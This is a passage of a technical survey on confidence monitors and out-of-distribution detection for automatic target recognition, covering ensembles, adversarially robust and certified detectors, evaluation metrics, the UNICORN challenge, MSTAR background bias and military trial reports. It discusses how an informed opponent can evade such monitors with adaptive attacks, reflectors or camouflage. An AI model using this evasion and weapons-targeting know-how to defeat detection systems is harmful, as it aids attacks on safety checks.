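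Klein and colleagues also tried their single-pass method with only the last layer probabilistic. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data, this reduced latency from 1,025 ms to 36 ms compared with making all layers probabilistic, while AUROC fell from 95.9% to 95.6%. On CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs, the same method classified only 38% of images correctly. A variational network with a sampled last layer reached 82%, so the single-pass approximation caused the failure. An engineer would have to test the method on radar or infrared image chips before relying on it.

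### Shared weights and distillation

Ensemble members can also share most of their weights. In *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024), each member has its own normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, and shares everything else. The normalisation layers make up about 1% of a single model's parameters, so five members need about 4% more memory than one. The paper reports no loss of accuracy and gains of up to about 1%.

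The method needs only "one forward pass" on hardware that processes several images together, but that pass contains a copy of the image for every member. With five members, most of the arithmetic is therefore still multiplied by five, and probably most of the energy too. Members that share so many weights may also share more of their errors.

*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) divides the channels of one network into groups, each of which forms a separate small network. This suits networks with spare capacity. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) found that, on ImageNet, a packed network was slower than an ordinary one and no better at rejecting its own errors.

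Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble, so it needs only one pass at runtime, although engineers must still train the whole ensemble first. If the new network learns only the average prediction, it loses information about how much the members disagree. With two members, it would learn (0.50, 0.50) both when they favor different classes with equal confidence and when each gives the two classes equal probability. Some versions therefore also learn how the members' predictions vary. That can work only to the extent that the members disagree on the training images, which don't include unlisted vehicles. Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy a radar monitor would lose through distillation.

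### Running the second network only when it matters

Xia and Bouganis's cascade keeps two complete networks but usually runs only one. The second network runs only if the first one's score is close to the threshold between accepting and rejecting, where its output is most likely to change the decision. Xia and Bouganis set the range of scores that triggers the second network to contain 20% of familiar images. The table gives their measurements for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ordinary processor. The middle column is the share of images that the system can accept if up to 5% of the accepted labels may be wrong.

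| System | Images accepted at 5% error | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks | 57.5% | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade of two | 57.0% | 50.6 ms |
| Packed ensemble of four | 53.7% | 67.6 ms |

The cascade took 27% more time than one network and kept most of the benefit of the second. It saves no memory, because both networks must be ready to run.

The saving can also shrink when conditions change, since unfamiliar images may fall inside the window more often than familiar ones. Xia and Bouganis suggest moving the window as scores arrive in operation, which requires a stream of images. A missile seeker has no such stream and must decide within a fixed time, so its designers would have to allow the full 84 ms for every chip.

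## Tests against adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has selected or altered to cause an error. In almost all the tests described so far, researchers chose the unknown objects without regard to how the monitor would score them. Such tests measure an average, so they don't show how a monitor handles adversarial inputs. An opponent would look for the objects that the monitor scores as most familiar. Suppose a monitor rejects 90% of unknown vehicles drawn at random. If an opponent can try 20 vehicles or disguises on a copy of the monitor, and the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the opponent will use one that does.

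### Three ways an adversarial input can end

A disguised vehicle that affects the system can lead to three outcomes:

- Wrong class with an alarm. The classifier labels a T72 as a truck, but the monitor flags the chip. The system abstains or asks a person, so the monitor has done its job.
- Wrong class without an alarm. The system acts on a false label. The same happens when it accepts an unlisted vehicle as a listed one.
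- False alarm on a genuine target. The classifier labels the T72 correctly, but the monitor flags the chip and the system abstains. A crew that only wants to escape an automatic seeker gains as much from this as from a wrong label.

A detector trained to resist one kind of adversarial error can still be vulnerable to another. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trained small networks on a two-dimensional toy problem. Training on altered outliers stopped outliers from passing as known points, but altered known points could still trigger false alarms. Training on altered known points prevented those false alarms but still let altered outliers pass as known. Only training on both protected against both errors.

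### A Bayesian monitor for manipulated radar images

Ye and colleagues tested whether a Bayesian network's uncertainty can reveal manipulated SAR images. They altered stored MSTAR images to imitate the effect of attaching one, two or three small reflectors to a vehicle. They trained three variational networks on 2,747 images of ten vehicle classes. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent.

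| Images | AConvNet | AlexNet | LConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97.3 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| 1 reflector | 47.7 | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| 2 reflectors | 15.5 | 22.2 | 15.6 |
| 3 reflectors | 8.0 | 17.1 | 12.8 |

The monitor raises an alarm when mutual information, the disagreement between networks sampled from the learned distribution, exceeds a threshold. The team tested it on 500 altered and 500 unaltered images for each number of reflectors. The monitor caught 66 to 86% of altered images with false alarms on 10% of unaltered ones, and 81 to 92% with false alarms on 20%.

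At the stricter setting, 14 to 34% of altered images passed without an alarm, and the system abstained on 10% of genuine images. If 1% of images are altered and the monitor detects 80% of them, about 93% of its alarms will be false.

Ye and colleagues set each threshold on 50 unaltered images and 50 images with the same kind of alteration as in the test. Matching the alteration to the test probably gave little unfair advantage, because their procedure picks the highest detection rate that keeps false alarms within the limit. This amounts to picking the lowest permitted threshold, which depends largely on the unaltered images. The small sample is a bigger concern, because a 10% false-alarm rate estimated from 50 images has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

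The team also mapped the pixels that most influenced the label, to show an analyst where to look. Maps that highlighted 100 of an image's 7,744 pixels included 69 to 94% of the added reflectors.

The study's main limitation is that Ye and colleagues tested alterations designed to mislead the classifier but none that were also designed to keep the uncertainty low. Their detection rates therefore apply to an opponent who doesn't know about the monitor or ignores it. An informed opponent could use the same alterations and might find better ones, so these rates are an upper limit on what the monitor would achieve against the strongest informed opponent. How much lower its detection rate would be is unknown.

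The idea behind the monitor appeared earlier in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017). Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about manipulated images, much as they were about images with random noise, and suggested using this uncertainty for detection.

### When the opponent knows about the monitor

Detectors that worked against attackers who didn't know about them have often failed against attackers who did. According to *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), attackers who adapt to a detector routinely evade detectors based on reconstruction error, feature distances or differences between predictions. Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported bypassing ten detection methods. A monitor's score and the classifier's label both depend on the image, so an attacker who knows how the monitor computes its score can search for inputs that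 affect both.

A monitor can keep its false-alarm guarantee and still miss adversarial inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a monitor with a certified limit on false alarms. In a stress test, the researchers moved the feature vectors of unknown inputs towards their nearest familiar neighbours. The monitor detected 61.5% of the original unknowns, 21.6% after they had moved a quarter of the way, 4.1% at halfway and 0.4% at three quarters. The average false-alarm rate stayed at about 5%, so the certificate still held.

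### Low confidence around outliers

Outlier exposure lowers confidence on a set of irrelevant training images, but not necessarily on slightly altered versions of them. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become overconfident far from their data, proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) to close this gap. For each outlier x′, the loss penalises the highest confidence the network gives to any image within a small distance ε:

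$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \log \max_k\, p_k(x'+\delta)\Big]$$

Here δ changes no pixel by more than ε. ACET gives no guarantee because training can only search for the highest confidence and may miss it.

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) replaces the search with a calculation called interval bound propagation. It treats each pixel value x as a range from x − ε to x + ε and works out the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, a unit with weights 3 and −2 and pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2 outputs 1.1. If ε = 0.01, its output must stay between 1.05 and 1.15.

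At the last layer, the calculation gives an upper bound u_kl on how far the logit of class k can lead that of class l. This limits the confidence:

$$\text{confidence} \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}, \qquad u_{kk}=0$$

GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) trains the network to keep an upper bound on its confidence small around outliers. The bound holds for every permitted change to the input, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the whole system. For example, with ten classes, if no class's logit can exceed another's by more than 1, confidence can't exceed about 23%.

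The table gives results in percent for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unknown images and changes of at most 1% of the brightness range. "Attacked" is the AUROC after the team searched for the most damaging changes to the unknown images, and "guaranteed" is a lower bound on the AUROC under any permitted change. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | Attacked | Guaranteed |
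|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD, bound on 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, bound on all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Outlier exposure had the best AUROC on unaltered images, but under attack it did slightly worse than ordinary training. ACET did best under attack, though Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that such figures may be too high, because some of their searches for damaging changes got stuck and missed them.

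GOOD barely reduced accuracy, but it made the monitor worse at detecting unaltered unknowns. The web photographs used as outliers included some objects from the CIFAR-10 classes, so forcing low confidence around all of them also lowered confidence on known images. Bounding confidence around only the easiest 80% of the photographs avoided much of this loss.

The guarantee was weaker when the unknowns looked more like the training classes. For a network trained on house numbers, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97% on every set of unknowns in the main comparison. For a network trained on handwritten digits, with larger permitted changes, it was 3% on handwritten letters, although the AUROC on unaltered letters was 99%. Unlisted vehicles resemble listed ones, as letters resemble digits, so a radar version might well have a weak guarantee.

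GOOD also protects only against altered out-of-distribution images. Certifying the labels of known images lowers accuracy much more. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with that kind of certificate, compared with 90.1% for their GOOD network. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) adds a separate certified detector to an existing classifier, which leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged whether or not the classifier itself resists altered inputs.

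### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

HALO trains on altered versions of both known images and outliers. The table compares its AUROC, in percent, with that of three other methods that use outliers, again with CIFAR-10 as known and CIFAR-100 as unknown. ATOM trains on altered outliers only, while ATD trains a separate detector on the features of a robust classifier. Alterations could reach about 3% of the brightness range.

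| Method | Unaltered | Unknowns altered | Known images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 91.4 | 49.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| ATD | 80.1 | 60.5 | 53.6 | 35.0 |
| HALO | 83.4 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 48.9 |

HALO scored 7 points lower than outlier exposure on unaltered images, and it was still slightly worse than guessing when both groups were altered. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also found that giving outliers more weight in training improved detection but slightly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

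The choice of outliers matters even more under attack. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) generates outliers that resemble the known images but show something else. In tests with one known class at a time, averaged over six datasets, these outliers gave an AUROC of 85.1% on unaltered images and 65.6% under attack. Random noise outliers gave 54.8% and 7.1%. The generator relies on a model trained on captioned photographs, so a radar version would need a substitute for that model.

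In Mirzaei and colleagues' test closest to target recognition, the CIFAR-10 classes were randomly split into 60% known and 40% unknown. A large pretrained network using softmax confidence had an AUROC of 96.8% on unaltered images and 1.6% under attack, while RODEO had 79.6% and 62.7%. RODEO's AUROC on unaltered images was therefore 17.2 percentage points lower, which is more than the slight loss that Mirzaei and colleagues call acceptable in exchange for robustness.

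Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, leave the classifier alone, so its accuracy doesn't change. Their method, ROSS, works as follows:

1. Make 25 copies of the image with random noise and compute an ordinary familiarity score for each.
2. Take the median m of the scores, and the median distance d of the scores from m.
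3. If m is below a threshold t that 95% of known validation images exceed, use m as the final score.
4. Otherwise, add a bonus for stability:

$$S = t + (m-t)\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

With t = 0.6, m = 0.8 and λ = 0.05, an image whose scores barely vary (d = 0.01) gets 1.8, while one whose scores vary more (d = 0.1) gets 0.9. The reasoning is that noise changes the scores of unknown images more than those of known ones.

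The amount of noise sets the balance between ordinary and adversarial performance. These results are averages over six sets of unknown images, with CIFAR-10 as the known set. The attack altered the unknown images by up to 3% of the brightness range.

| Noise (standard deviation) | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 54.3% |
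| 0.25 | 58.8% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1 and describe the loss on unaltered images as minimal. But the share of unaltered unknowns accepted at the FPR95 threshold was 46%, up from 32% at the lowest noise level, and the AUROC under attack was still close to chance. Processing the 25 copies together on a desktop graphics card added only about 2 milliseconds per image, but a small onboard computer might have to process them one at a time.

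Most of these attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS itself. In a smaller check with five copies, attacks aimed directly at ROSS did less damage, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. This is limited evidence of robustness, because the direct attacks may have been poorly designed.

### A certificate paid for in false alarms

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, certify detection for known objects whose labels an opponent tries to change. Suppose a network's logits can change by at most L times the size of a change to the image, and the opponent's changes have a size of at most ε. The proof then takes three steps:

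1. On the original image, the correct class leads every other class.
2. A change of size ε can shift the gap between any two logits by at most √2·Lε.
3. If a wrong class now leads, its lead over the correct class is therefore at most √2·Lε, and so is its lead over the runner-up.

A monitor that flags every image with a lead this small will catch every successful change within the limit, even if the opponent knows the rule. It will also flag every unaltered image with a lead this small. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with a limit of ε = 0.5, one version of the detector raised false alarms on 93.6% of unaltered images. Retraining the network on altered images reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of altered images. With a larger network and a limit of ε = 0.1, the false alarm rate was 3.6% and the detector caught every altered image.

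L is usually impractical to calculate for standard networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it separately for each image. In tests on CIFAR-10, their detectors rejected every altered image, but the certificate covered only 62 to 82% of them. The certificate also can't cover an unlisted vehicle, because the proof starts from an image that the network labels correctly.

### Pixel changes, camouflage and decoys

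The tests of the robust and certified detectors above all used digital changes to photographs or feature vectors. To make such changes in a radar image, an opponent would need access to the radar system, which Ye and colleagues consider hardly feasible. They therefore studied reflectors on the vehicle, but added them to stored images and reported no field measurements. None of these studies tested camouflage nets or decoys.

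A limit on pixel changes describes physical countermeasures poorly. Speckle alone can change a radar pixel by far more than 3%, so two images of the same undisguised tank may differ by more than the limit. A net or reflectors can change part of the image completely. A decoy is a new object built to look like a listed one, rather than an altered image, so the limit doesn't apply to it.

A crew also has to disguise its vehicle before it knows the radar's viewing angle, while a pixel change can be fitted to a single image. A monitor could therefore perform better or worse against pixel changes than against real disguises.

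In Novak and colleagues' 1993 tests, real radar camouflage often made the system reject genuine targets even though, as far as their paper shows, nobody had designed the camouflage with the system's thresholds in mind.

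## Benchmarks, blind challenges and evaluation metrics

Most results for monitors so far are AUROC figures. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but a monitor in the field does need one, and engineers have to set it before they have seen the unknown objects. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare those objects are. For both reasons, it can make a monitor look more useful than it is.

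### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a recogniser processes 10,000 chips, 100 of which show unlisted vehicles. The monitor accepts 95% of the known chips and 30% of the unknown ones, so its FPR95 is 30%. It flags 495 of the 9,900 known chips and 70 of the 100 unknown ones. Only 70 of its 565 alarms (12%) are correct, and it misses 30 unlisted vehicles.

On a test set with 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown chips, the same monitor would raise 3,750 alarms, and 93% of them would be right. Its AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both cases. If a share π of the chips is unknown, and the monitor flags a share d of the unknown chips and a share f of the known ones, the share of alarms that are right is

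$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 1% of chips are unknown, this monitor would have to reduce the share of known chips it flags from 5% to 0.7%, while still catching 70% of unknown chips, for half of its alarms to be correct.

AUROC is a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. An FPR95 of 30% is compatible with any AUROC from 66.5% to 98.5%, because FPR95 fixes only one point on the ROC curve. Lee and Kim's radar monitor had an AUROC of 93%, but its preset threshold caught only 9% of the omitted vehicles.

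FPR95 is closer to what an operator experiences, but researchers define it in two ways. Han, He and colleagues (2025) report both in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*. They trained networks on 54 classes of plankton and used 26 less common ones as unknowns. With OpenMax, a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 89% of the unknown ones, while a threshold that flagged 95% of the unknown images flagged only 17% of the known ones. Both figures are called FPR95, and both describe the same monitor, which had an AUROC of 90%. They differ so much because about 12% of the known images scored in the same range as most of the unknown ones.

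A stricter limit on false alarms can also make a detector miss many more unknown objects. ViM, the best method in this test, missed 23% of the unknown plankton when it flagged 5% of known images, and 64% when it flagged 1%. In the stream of 10,000 chips, 13% of its alarms would be correct at the 5% setting and 27% at the 1% setting.

### Calibration error and risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows an operator how many of the accepted labels are wrong. To draw one, a researcher sorts the inputs by the monitor's score, accepts the most familiar first, and plots the error rate among accepted inputs against the share accepted. Xia and Bouganis found that a single network could accept 54.2% of images at a 5% error rate, which is one point on such a curve.

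In the example, suppose the classifier labels 90% of known chips correctly, and the monitor flags right and wrong labels on those chips equally often. Without a monitor, 1,090 of the 10,000 labels are wrong, or 10.9%. With the monitor, the system labels 9,435 chips, and about 10.3% of those labels are wrong. The improvement is small because most errors are on listed vehicles. A perfect error detector that rejected the same number of chips would cut the error rate to 5.6%.

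Calibration error measures how closely confidence matches accuracy, so it can be zero even if the system gives every chip the same confidence. AUROC and the risk–coverage curve depend only on how confidence ranks the chips, so halving every confidence would leave both unchanged but make a well-calibrated system poorly calibrated.

| Measure | Question it answers | Does it depend on how common unknowns are? |
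|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How often does a known chip score as more familiar than an unknown one? | No |
| FPR95 | What share of unknowns passes if the monitor flags 5% of known chips? | No |
| Alarm precision | How often is an alarm right? | Yes |
| Calibration error | Are labels given with 80% confidence right 80% of the time? | Yes |
| Risk–coverage curve | What share of labels is wrong if the system answers only some inputs? | Yes |

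The measures that depend on the mix of objects are the ones an operator can use directly, but they are harder to publish because someone has to assume how common unlisted vehicles will be. Reporting them for several assumed shares of these vehicles would help.

### Do rankings carry over to other images?

OpenOOD is a public platform that compares OOD detection methods on photographs under a common protocol. This removes differences in how research teams test their methods, but the resulting ranking may not hold for other kinds of images.

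*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, a large comparison by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Oxford, reports a clear failure of this kind. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and six other image collections as unknowns, outlier exposure raised the average AUROC of the maximum-logit score from 94.4% to 98.6%. The researchers then tested larger or more specialised datasets, where the unknowns were new classes of the same general kind. The table gives the AUROC in percent for unknowns that differ clearly from the known classes and for those that closely resemble them.

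| Dataset | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, photographs of places | Outlier exposure, varied web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 80 / 75 | 82 / 76 | 79 / 73 |
| Bird species | 88 / 79 | 79 / 74 | 75 / 70 |
| Car models | 94 / 82 | 91 / 79 | 84 / 71 |
| Aircraft types | 91 / 83 | 88 / 79 | 74 / 67 |

Outlier exposure made detection worse on birds, cars and aircraft, whichever outliers the team used. The paper attributes the method's earlier success largely to training outliers that lay close to the test unknowns in feature space, so training had partly covered the test. Inkawhich's radar results fit this explanation, since his outliers were mostly ships and did little to help detect omitted land vehicles.

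More accurate networks were better at detecting unknowns on the small datasets but worse at it on the large ones. Maximum logit and the energy score were the most stable across these tests, and the paper recommends scores of this type.

That recommendation did not hold up for plankton. Han and colleagues tested 22 methods on three groups of unknowns. Some of their AUROC figures, in percent:

| Score | Less common plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated image collections |
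|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | over 99.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.4 | 96.7 | over 99.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 94.9 | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| Maximum softmax | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Energy | 94.7 | 87.5 | 94.1 |

The energy score did much better than maximum softmax on unrelated images but much worse on bubbles and particles, which an underwater camera records far more often. Part of the difference may come from the networks. Han and colleagues tried up to nine networks for each method and reported the one with the best AUROC on the unknowns, a choice nobody can make before deployment. ViM's lead doesn't carry over to radar either. It reached only 75% in Lee and Kim's original MSTAR groups, against 91% for Mahalanobis distance.

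Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested six methods on photographs of apple leaves, with four diseases and healthy leaves as the known classes. Flowers served as the unknowns most similar to leaves:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | 79% | 75% |
| Outlier exposure | 83% | 85% |
| Energy training with outliers | 95% | 21% |

Outlier exposure has a better AUROC than the separate outputs but a worse FPR95. If 1% of inputs were unknowns, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Energy training used the same 1,600 outlier images and did far better, so the outliers alone don't explain the poor result.

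Shah reports an AUROC for plain softmax confidence on flowers of 0.415 in the results table but 0.58 in the text, so the correct figure is uncertain. Reversing the direction of the score would turn 0.415 into roughly 0.58. On the same network, distance to the nearest training images reached 0.81, so the features contained information that softmax confidence did not capture.

Benchmarks built from photographs, plankton or leaves are useful mainly for ruling methods out and for showing that a team should test several scores on data from its own sensor. Their rankings cannot determine which monitor to use on a radar.

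### The 2023 UNICORN challenge

*Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge Results* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2023) describes a blind challenge in target recognition, organised with the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The challenge uses the UNICORN (Unified Coincident Optical and Radar for Recognition) data, collected by an aircraft that imaged Dayton, Ohio, with radar and an optical camera. The 2023 edition added unknown objects to the challenge, which had previously measured only accuracy.

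Teams trained on 459,262 pairs of radar and optical chips showing ten vehicle types. Sedans made up 79% of them, and flatbed trucks with trailers only 0.16%. The test set had 200 pairs of each type and 3,745 pairs of unknown objects: sedans and SUVs with trailers, people on foot, planes and a mixed group. In one track, the systems saw only the radar chip at test time. In the other, they saw both. Each team submitted a label and a confidence for every test item, and the organisers computed

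$$\text{score} = 0.75 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.25 \times \text{AUROC}$$

One point of accuracy was therefore worth as much as three points of AUROC. Going from random guessing to perfect detection of unknowns would add only 0.125 to the score, the same as about 17 points of accuracy. The top three teams in each track were:

| Track | Team | Accuracy | AUROC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | fcai21 | 63.2% | 71% | 0.65 |
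| Radar | Running | 59.2% | 80% | 0.64 |
| Radar | qingqing | 53.2% | 85% | 0.61 |
| Radar and optical | overfittinghhh | 89.6% | 68% | 0.84 |
| Radar and optical | txccc | 88.8% | 68% | 0.84 |
| Radar and optical | doggie | 69.8% | 85% | 0.74 |

In each track, the top-ten team that was best at detecting unknown objects finished third. If the metrics had been weighted equally, Running would have won the radar track and fcai21 would have dropped to third. The winner of the combined track used the average confidence of several classifiers as its familiarity score, and in almost a third of comparisons it scored an unknown object as more familiar than a known one. The same people entered the radar track under another team name with the same approach, and their AUROC there was 44%, which is worse than guessing.

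Accuracy rose by 73% with radar and 75% with both sensors, relative to the best 2022 results of 36.4% and 51.1%. (The abstract lists these improvements as 173% and 175%, which are the ratios of the new results to the 2022 results.) Low and colleagues attribute the gains to better network designs and training methods, and report that the 2022 systems did about as well on the refined data as they had before.

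Some of the gain may come from training on the test images. The organisers hid the labels but gave teams the images, and four of the teams that described their methods used the images for training. The team fcai21 had its network label the test images, discarded clusters that looked like outliers, and retrained on the most confident labels. The team Running trained a separate detector with the lowest-confidence test images as examples of unknowns, so the detector learned from the same objects it was supposed to find.

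Several teams also noticed that the test set contained repeated scenes. They grouped near-identical images and gave each group the label that most of its members had received. The organisers' limit of six final submissions per team doesn't prevent any of this.

The challenge also avoided the two practical problems from the start of this section. Teams submitted a confidence instead of a decision, so they didn't have to choose a threshold. 65% of the test items were unknown, so even random alarms would have been right 65% of the time.

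Later editions still combined accuracy and AUROC but changed the data. *Multi-Modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Low et al., 2024) describes an enhanced version of UNICORN and a revised format that concentrates on radar classification. The competition page, CodaLab's *PBVS 2024 Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge*, lists a separate score for unknowns but says the organisers mainly use the weighted total to select the top entries. The classes became even less balanced. *PBVS 2024 Solution* (2024), by one of the entrants, reports that the largest class was over 1,000 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 510 times in 2023.

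The 2025 edition started from the 2024 design, according to *4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues, 2025). *CSRN Cross Sensor Robust Recognition Network* (2025) claims first place in the 2025 radar task with an accuracy of 31.8%, half that of the 2023 winner. The two results are not directly comparable because the data and format changed, but such a low winning accuracy suggests that radar recognition of ordinary vehicles is far from solved, despite the 99% scores on MSTAR.

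### Why MSTAR scores are too high

MSTAR has only ten vehicle types, and its training and test images are very similar. Their depression angles differ by only 2°, and each type has about 370 training chips, or roughly one for each degree around the vehicle, so most test chips have a close match in the training set. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that the images of one vehicle type often all share the same background, so a network can learn to recognise the background instead of the vehicle.

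Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods exploited the shared ground. Shaya repeated the test with a modern network. He set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every chip to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network, trained and tested only on these frames, still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

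A network trained only on a square around the vehicle scored 98.5%, so the vehicle alone is also sufficient. These two results show what information the chips contain, but not which part a network uses when it sees both. To find that out, researchers have to alter the input of a network trained on whole chips. Shaya cites such a test by Belloni and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the ground and to 27% without the vehicle. Some of that drop may have occurred because the altered chips look unnatural.

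Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured the ground's contribution with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the players are the ground clutter C, the target T and its shadow S. Let v be the logit of the correct class when the network sees only the listed regions and noise fills the rest. The clutter's credit is its average effect over all the orders in which the regions could be added:

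$$\phi_C = \tfrac13\big[v(C)-v(\varnothing)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(CT)-v(T)\big]+\tfrac16\big[v(CS)-v(S)\big]+\tfrac13\big[v(CTS)-v(TS)\big]$$

Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the total credit. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied most on clutter, which received 50% of the credit, compared with only 27% for the vehicle. One cause was that the ratio of vehicle to ground brightness differed between classes but was similar in training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomly varied the ground's brightness to remove this cue, the clutter's share fell, but large networks still used its texture.

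Newer data and larger models have not stopped networks from identifying targets by their background. On ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's network scored 63% with the vehicle removed, against 2.5% for guessing. The official split probably contributes to this, because it divides the images at random and can put near-identical views of one vehicle in both the training and test sets. When Shaya tested on new scenes, accuracy from the background alone fell from 76% to 7%, so the cue is of little use in a new place. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and Shaya's ordinary network both scored 99.1% on whole MSTAR chips, so the standard benchmark score does not distinguish them. On the frames of ground alone, SARATR-X scored 79%, 6 points more than Shaya's network.

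Neither Shaya nor Li and colleagues measured an OOD score, so it is unknown how much the ground inflates the AUROC of radar monitors. Researchers could find out by erasing the vehicles from images of both the known and the omitted types, then training and testing the monitor on what remains. An AUROC well above 50% would mean that the monitor can separate the two groups by the fields where the vehicles stood.

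## Reports from military trials and test programmes

A military trial, unlike benchmarks built from MSTAR or UNICORN, can test a monitor on new sensors, terrain and vehicles at the same time. But public accounts of military use and testing mostly cover recognisers and contain little about monitors.

### The Air Force model that was "confidently wrong"

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent test of an experimental target recognition program, which Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25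 percent of the time" but estimated its accuracy at 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

The radar experiments make the change of angle a plausible cause, but the sensor and the number of missiles also changed, and the account isn't detailed enough to determine how much each contributed. It omits the name of the dataset, the type of sensor, the number of images and the accuracy in the first test. It is also unclear whether the 25% figure covers missiles that the program failed to find.

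The sample size is missing, but even a small sample could show that the program's accuracy was far below 90%. If it was right on 5 of 20 independent images, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 11% to 47%. However, images from one flight over the same few missiles would not be independent.

How the 90% confidence figure was calculated matters more. If it was the program's average confidence, the expected calibration error was at least 65 percentage points. Even if every correct label had 100% confidence, the wrong ones would have averaged about 87%. Simpson may instead have meant that the program was confident about 90% of its labels, in which case at least 65% of all its labels were both confident and wrong.

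Neither reading shows that a monitor would have failed. If the correct labels all had 100% confidence and the wrong ones all had 87%, a threshold of 95% would separate them perfectly, however bad the calibration. A check of the recorded viewing angle, like the one Shaya proposes for radar, might also have caught the problem. Simpson mentions no monitor, so the account supports only the claim that high confidence is not enough evidence that a recogniser still works after a change of sensor and view.

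Some retellings have changed details. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes the surface-to-surface missile as a surface-to-air missile. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the 25% accuracy was in "real conditions", although Defense One described only a test and did not say where it took place. Both retellings repeat one general's remarks, so they are not further evidence.

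### Accuracy figures from Maven and Ukraine

The same Air Force Times article gives accuracy figures for the Maven Smart System, a US military platform that combines satellite images, drone video and radar data to identify targets. It says Maven identifies about 60% of objects correctly, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. It attributes these figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the system in 2026.

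These figures measure the recogniser's accuracy but don't show whether its confidence also falls in bad weather. If it does, a simple confidence threshold could filter out many of the wrong labels. If confidence stays high, as it did in Simpson's example, the same threshold would miss most of them.

In the same article, Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to the reporter leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. The operator therefore does part of what a runtime monitor would do, so a record of successful strikes would reflect the performance of both the operator and the software.

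### JATIC and the DataEval library

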